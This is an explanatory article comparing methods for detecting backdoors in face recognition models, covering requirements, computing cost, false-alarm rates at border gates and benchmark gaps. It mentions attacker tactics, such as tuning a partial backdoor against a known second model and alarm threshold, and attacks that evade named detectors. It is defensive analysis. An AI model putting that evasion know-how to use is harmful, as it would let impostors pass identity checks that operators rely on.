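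To evade a detector that examines one model, an attacker needs to control only that model. Model pairing adds a second, independent model that the attacker may never have touched. Even a backdoor that is undetectable offline has to change the first model's output when the impostor presents the trigger.

The attacker could plant the same backdoor in both models, or use a partial one that matches the victim without triggering the alarm. Tuning a partial backdoor is easier for an attacker who has a copy of the other model and knows the alarm threshold. Unnervik and colleagues measured miss rates on untuned backdoors, so a determined attacker might evade detection more often. An operator can make tuning harder by choosing the second model after the first supplier has delivered and keeping that choice private. Secrecy gives limited protection if the operator picks from a handful of popular public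 models, because an attacker could tune the backdoor against all of them.

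## How do the methods compare in accuracy, cost and assumptions?

No single detector suits every defender or every kind of backdoor. A defender's access rules out some methods regardless of their accuracy. For example, a bank that rents face recognition through an online service can't inspect the model's weights, and some methods that don't need weights require thousands of reference models instead.

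### What each method requires

The table below is based on Unnervik and colleagues' comparison of eleven methods and a nearly identical table in Unnervik's thesis. The three added methods are early identity pruning, the trigger search DECREE, and the vote among vision-language models from *From Detection to Correction*.

| Method | When it runs | What the defender needs | Backdoors it suits | Tested on open-set face models | Computing cost |
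|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Offline | All the training data, including any poison, and internal values | Poisoned data, if the poison is a minority under each name | No | A training run, a pass over the data and usually retraining |
| Early identity pruning | During training | Training data and control of the training | All-to-one, with false labels under one name | Yes | Almost none |
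| Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, FeatureRE | Offline | Weights and a classification layer, plus clean images except for DeepInspect | Mainly all-to-one | No | One search per identity |
| DECREE | Offline | Weights and unlabelled images | Probably all-to-one with a fixed patch | No, only general image encoders | Under 20 seconds for a small encoder |
| MNTD | Offline | Some clean data and thousands of reference models | Those similar to its reference backdoors | No | About 14 hours of preparation for digit models, then milliseconds |
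| Weight comparison | Offline | Weights, clean training data and clean reference models | Any in principle, tested on one-to-one | On face extractors, but without using their embeddings | 18 to 135 training runs |
| STRIP | Run-time | Clean images and class probabilities | All-to-one | No | About ten extra model runs per image |
| SentiNet | Run-time | Weights and clean images | All-to-one with a small patch | No | About 2.5 seconds per image |
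| Model pairing | Run-time | A second model and unlabelled faces | Any in principle, tested on one-to-one | Yes | One extra network per image |
| Vision-language vote | Run-time or on training data | Only the photographs | Triggers that look out of place | Doesn't use the recognition model | Five queries to large models per image |

Some of these entries differ from the published tables. Unnervik and colleagues list only clean reference networks as a requirement for MNTD, but the full method also needs backdoored ones. They mark DeepInspect as needing white-box access, although its title includes the term "black-box". Unnervik groups it with the methods that compute gradients through the network, so a buyer who can only query the model may not be able to use it.

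Unnervik's table lists only model pairing as tested on open-set recognition, but he counts two such methods in the accompanying text. The other is probably the weight comparison, which he tried on networks that produce embeddings.

The published tables also include NIC, which checks a network's internal values at run time. Like SentiNet, it needs the network's weights and some clean images. Unnervik lists no open-set test of it.

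### Testing a model once or checking every image

An offline test can keep a backdoored model out of use, but only if the tester correctly guesses what the trigger is like. DECREE's search, for example, relies on the trigger being a small pattern that works on everyone. A run-time detector can examine the real trigger, but by then the system is already in use and earlier attacks may have succeeded.

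When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one public face model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and DECREE works as well on these models as it did on general image encoders, where it flagged 1.8% of clean models and missed 0.9% of backdoored ones. Among 1,000 models, it would raise about 18 false alarms and one correct one. Most buyers could accept this, since they can usually find another model. A model that passed would have only about a 1 in 109,000 chance of containing a backdoor.

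That figure assumes that DECREE can find every kind of backdoor. If half of the backdoors in circulation were one-to-one and DECREE missed all of those, a model that passed would still have about a 1 in 1,950 chance of containing a backdoor, only about half the original risk. Halving DECREE's miss rate on all-to-one backdoors would barely lower that chance, but adding a second test that could find one-to-one backdoors would lower it a great deal.

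The defender runs an offline test once for each version of the model the supplier sends, while a run-time check adds computation for every image. At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, STRIP's ten blends would take about a minute of computing in total, based on its speed on small traffic-sign models. SentiNet would take about seven hours, and the vision-language vote would require 50,000 queries.

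Model pairing falls between these extremes. The systems that Le Roux and colleagues tested already run three networks on each photograph, so adding a second extractor would bring the total to four. For many operators, staff time spent on false alarms may cost more than the computing.

### What a false-alarm rate means at a gate

Attacks are probably very rare, so nearly all of a run-time detector's alarms will be false even if its false-alarm rate looks low. Suppose 100,000 people present their faces at a gate and one is an impostor wearing the trigger. The gate pairs a backdoored FaceNet with InsightFace and translates FaceNet's embeddings into InsightFace's space. With the large checkerboard trigger, Unnervik and colleagues measured miss rates of 12.78%, 49.30% and 91.25% for this pair at their three settings.

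| Clean faces flagged | Honest people stopped | Chance of catching the impostor | Honest people stopped per impostor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 87% | 5,700 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 51% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 1,100 |

The last column divides the number of honest people stopped by the chance of catching the impostor. Going from the 5% setting to the 0.1% setting stops 4,900 fewer honest people but raises the impostor's chance of getting through from 13% to 91%. If an officer takes one minute to resolve each alarm, the three settings require about 83, 17 and less than 2 hours of work.

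The officer's response to an alarm matters as much as the threshold. Comparing the person with their passport photograph could expose an impostor, but only asking them to look at the camera again gives an impostor another chance. At the 1% setting, an impostor with two tries would get through about 74% of the time if the two results were independent. Officers who have dealt with a thousand false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously.

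The choice of second model can matter more than the threshold. When Unnervik and colleagues paired the backdoored FaceNet with a clean FaceNet instead of InsightFace, the miss rate at the 1% setting was 1.54%. The gate would still stop about 1,000 honest people but would catch the impostor 98% of the time. However, two such similar models are more likely to share a backdoor.

An operator could also combine two kinds of detector and stop only people whom both flag. The vision-language vote flagged 3.5% of clean faces in tests. If its errors were independent of the pair's, using it with the pair's 5% setting would stop about 175 honest people instead of 5,000. The chance of catching an impostor with an obvious sticker might stay near 87%. However, the vote would probably not flag an impostor wearing real sunglasses, so the combination would miss one whom the pair alone would have caught.

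### A buyer with only an interface

How much a defender can inspect depends on who trains and runs the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses* (Le Roux et al., 2024) identifies backdoors as a significant threat to face recognition, partly because companies commonly outsource both training and hosting.

A company that rents face recognition online receives only embeddings or match scores, so it can't use any method that needs the model's weights. STRIP and MNTD don't need weights, but STRIP needs class probabilities, which an open-set service doesn't return, and MNTD would require training thousands of face models.

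If the service returns embeddings, the company can pair it with its own model. If the service also accepts whole photographs, the company's model can use its own face detector and alignment, and a backdoor in the supplier's detector may then also make the two models disagree.

If the service returns only match scores, the company can't translate embeddings, but it can enrol everyone in two systems and require both to match. It can also have vision-language models check the photographs, if its privacy rules allow this.

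The company can't examine the model's weights before using it, and the supplier may replace the model at any time. A test from January may not apply to the model running in June. Run-time checks at least apply to whichever model processed the photograph. If a new model arranges faces differently, the company will have to refit the translator. A sudden increase in alarms would be a sign of such a change.

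### An operator who downloads a public model

An operator who has the weights can start with the checks that require the least work. Comparing the file with the publisher's original shows whether someone has altered it since publication, but not whether the original was clean. The singular values of the last layer can reveal the simpler weight edits. Searching for a pattern that makes embeddings collapse requires only a public collection of faces, but the operator must set the cutoff using face extractors they already trust.

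Neural Cleanse is probably not worth the time here, even with an added classification layer. *BadEncoder* (2021), which presents an attack on general image encoders, tested Neural Cleanse on classifiers built on a backdoored encoder, and every score was below the cutoff of 2. In a similar test by Feng and colleagues, it detected the backdoor in only one of three classifiers.

Attackers can also prepare for these tests. *FIDA* (2026) presents an attack on face encoders trained without names and reports that the attack evades several detectors. These include SymND, which the paper describes as the first detector designed for such encoders.

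None of these checks is likely to find a one-to-one backdoor in an extractor, and few operators could train the clean models needed to compare weights. Model pairing is the most practical option for such backdoors.

Pairing does not protect against shared backdoors, partial backdoors tuned to avoid an alarm, or insiders who enrol with an optimised mask. The operator therefore also has to supervise enrolment and test the face detector and antispoofing network separately.

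### A developer with the training data

A developer can choose from the most methods, but an attacker also has more ways to interfere. Unnervik and colleagues list rented computers, outside datasets, pretrained models and a malicious team member as possible routes.

The developer can protect against poisoned photographs from outside by limiting the number of photographs per person and using early identity pruning when training from scratch. These measures require few resources and target all-to-one backdoors. Clustering each person's embeddings may reveal a one-to-one backdoor if the poisoned photographs are a minority in the victim's file.

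The vision-language vote can also check training photographs, where false alarms matter much less than at a gate. Checking the nearly 500,000 photographs in CASIA-WebFace would take about 2.5 million queries and, at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, wrongly flag around 17,000 of them. The developer could discard these, but that would probably remove more photographs of people who wear heavy make-up and could make the model less accurate for them.

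Unnervik and colleagues also describe two general defences that act during training. One filters out suspicious inputs and prevents the network from learning linear decision regions, which the defence's developers consider a sign of a backdoor. The other repeatedly tests the model on its own training data and removes images that appear poisoned until it finds no more.

None of these checks stops a team member who edits the weights after training. Someone who controls the training program could also switch the checks off or change the loss function. Repeating some of the training steps on independent computers, as Jia and colleagues propose, might reveal a changed loss function. To detect an edit made after training, the developer would have to compare the released file with a copy that the team member couldn't alter.

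### Why published accuracies can't be ranked

The same detector can look excellent in one test and poor in another:

| Detector | A favourable result | A much worse result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Missed at most 1.85% of digital triggers | Missed 59% to 89% of worn triggers |
| Neural Cleanse | AUC of 0.92 on handwritten digits | AUC of 0.54 on small colour photographs |
| Weight comparison | AUC of 1.00 when training changed only the last layers | AUC of 0.78 at best when training changed more layers |
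| Model pairing | Missed 1.5% with two FaceNets | Missed 49% with FaceNet and InsightFace |

STRIP did worse on worn triggers even though the testers allowed five times as many false alarms. Because one method's results can differ this much between tests, ranking methods by each paper's best figure would mostly show which researchers chose the easiest test.

A miss rate also means something different for each method. If Neural Cleanse misses 10%, one backdoored model in ten goes into use. If spectral signatures miss 10%, a tenth of the poisoned photographs stay in the training data, which may or may not be enough to plant a backdoor. If model pairing misses 10%, one attack in ten gets through, and the attacker may be able to try again.

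The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are in the test. *From Detection to Correction* poisoned between 10% and 17% of the images in each of its test sets. In the two face collections, the vote correctly flagged 27 images and wrongly flagged 6, so 82% of its alarms were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only one presentation in 100,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 3,500 would be correct.

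Researchers also define a successful attack in different ways, which can change which backdoors appear most dangerous. Le Roux and colleagues count a landmark attack on a face detector as successful when the predicted landmarks are closer to the attacker's rotated positions than to the normal ones. The table lists the success rate under this definition beside the survival rate in a complete system that uses the same detector.

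| Trigger | Success against the detector alone | Survival rate in one complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.3% | 29.4% |
| Wave at 30% strength | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Wave at 16% strength | 87.3% | 7.8% |

In tests of the detector alone, the patch is the most effective trigger and the two waves are about equally effective. In the complete system, the stronger wave works three times as often as the patch and twelve times as often as the weaker wave. A defence that stops the patch but misses the stronger wave could therefore do well in a test of the detector but give little protection in practice.

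Even a paper's stated assumptions can be hard to compare with those of other papers. *From Detection to Correction* describes a defender who has no verified clean data, yet its correction step uses a classifier trained only on clean data. It also describes the poisoned photographs as keeping their original labels in some places and getting the target's label in others. The difference matters because some searches of the training data can find poisoned photographs with false labels but not those with true ones.

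Results also depend on who runs the test, because detector papers choose which attacks to test against and attack papers choose the detectors' settings. *FIDA*, for example, set the alarm threshold for the detector DeDe at 1.5 times the average score for clean images. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms, so a single setting can't show how well the detector can perform.

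Results from closed-set models are a particularly uncertain guide to open-set ones. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in detecting adversarial examples. Detectors developed for object recognition often fail on face verification, and those developed for faces have worked mainly when there were few people and the same people appeared in training and testing.

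### Benchmarks and guidance

A shared benchmark would remove many of these differences by testing every detector on the same backdoored models and triggers, with the same false-alarm limits. In 2024, Unnervik listed seven software toolkits for backdoor research, including BackdoorBench and tools from the US TrojAI programme. He found that most implement the same published methods and include little on face recognition. He also couldn't find any dataset that contained poisoned images, so each research group had to make its own.

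Le Roux and colleagues have since built a benchmark for complete face recognition systems. It contains 4,096 photographs of 256 people, with half the photographs showing live faces and half showing fakes. The live photographs alone give 7,168 pairs of the same person and more than two million pairs of different people. The researchers used the benchmark to measure attacks, but it could also be used to compare run-time detectors across the same 20 systems and 15 attack scenarios. The benchmark would also need one-to-one backdoors, since the study focuses on all-to-one attacks.

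Detector studies could also report errors the way ordinary face recognition tests do. Following guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, Le Roux and colleagues fix the false match rate at one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 and report how many genuine pairs the model rejects. A detector study could fix the false-alarm rate at 0.1% and report the miss rate separately for patches, worn objects and make-up.

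To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester must run it on about 3,000 clean images without a single alarm. In *From Detection to Correction*, GPT-4.1 raised no false alarms on 173 clean faces, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.7%, which would mean stopping 1,700 of every 100,000 honest people.

Official rules for face images don't solve the problem either. Some systems check photographs against quality standards such as ISO/IEC 29794-5 or the rules of ICAO, the UN agency that sets passport photo standards. In a preliminary test by Le Roux and colleagues with an off-the-shelf quality model, most of the attacks appeared to comply with ICAO's rules. Operators who follow such rules therefore still need a separate check for backdoors.
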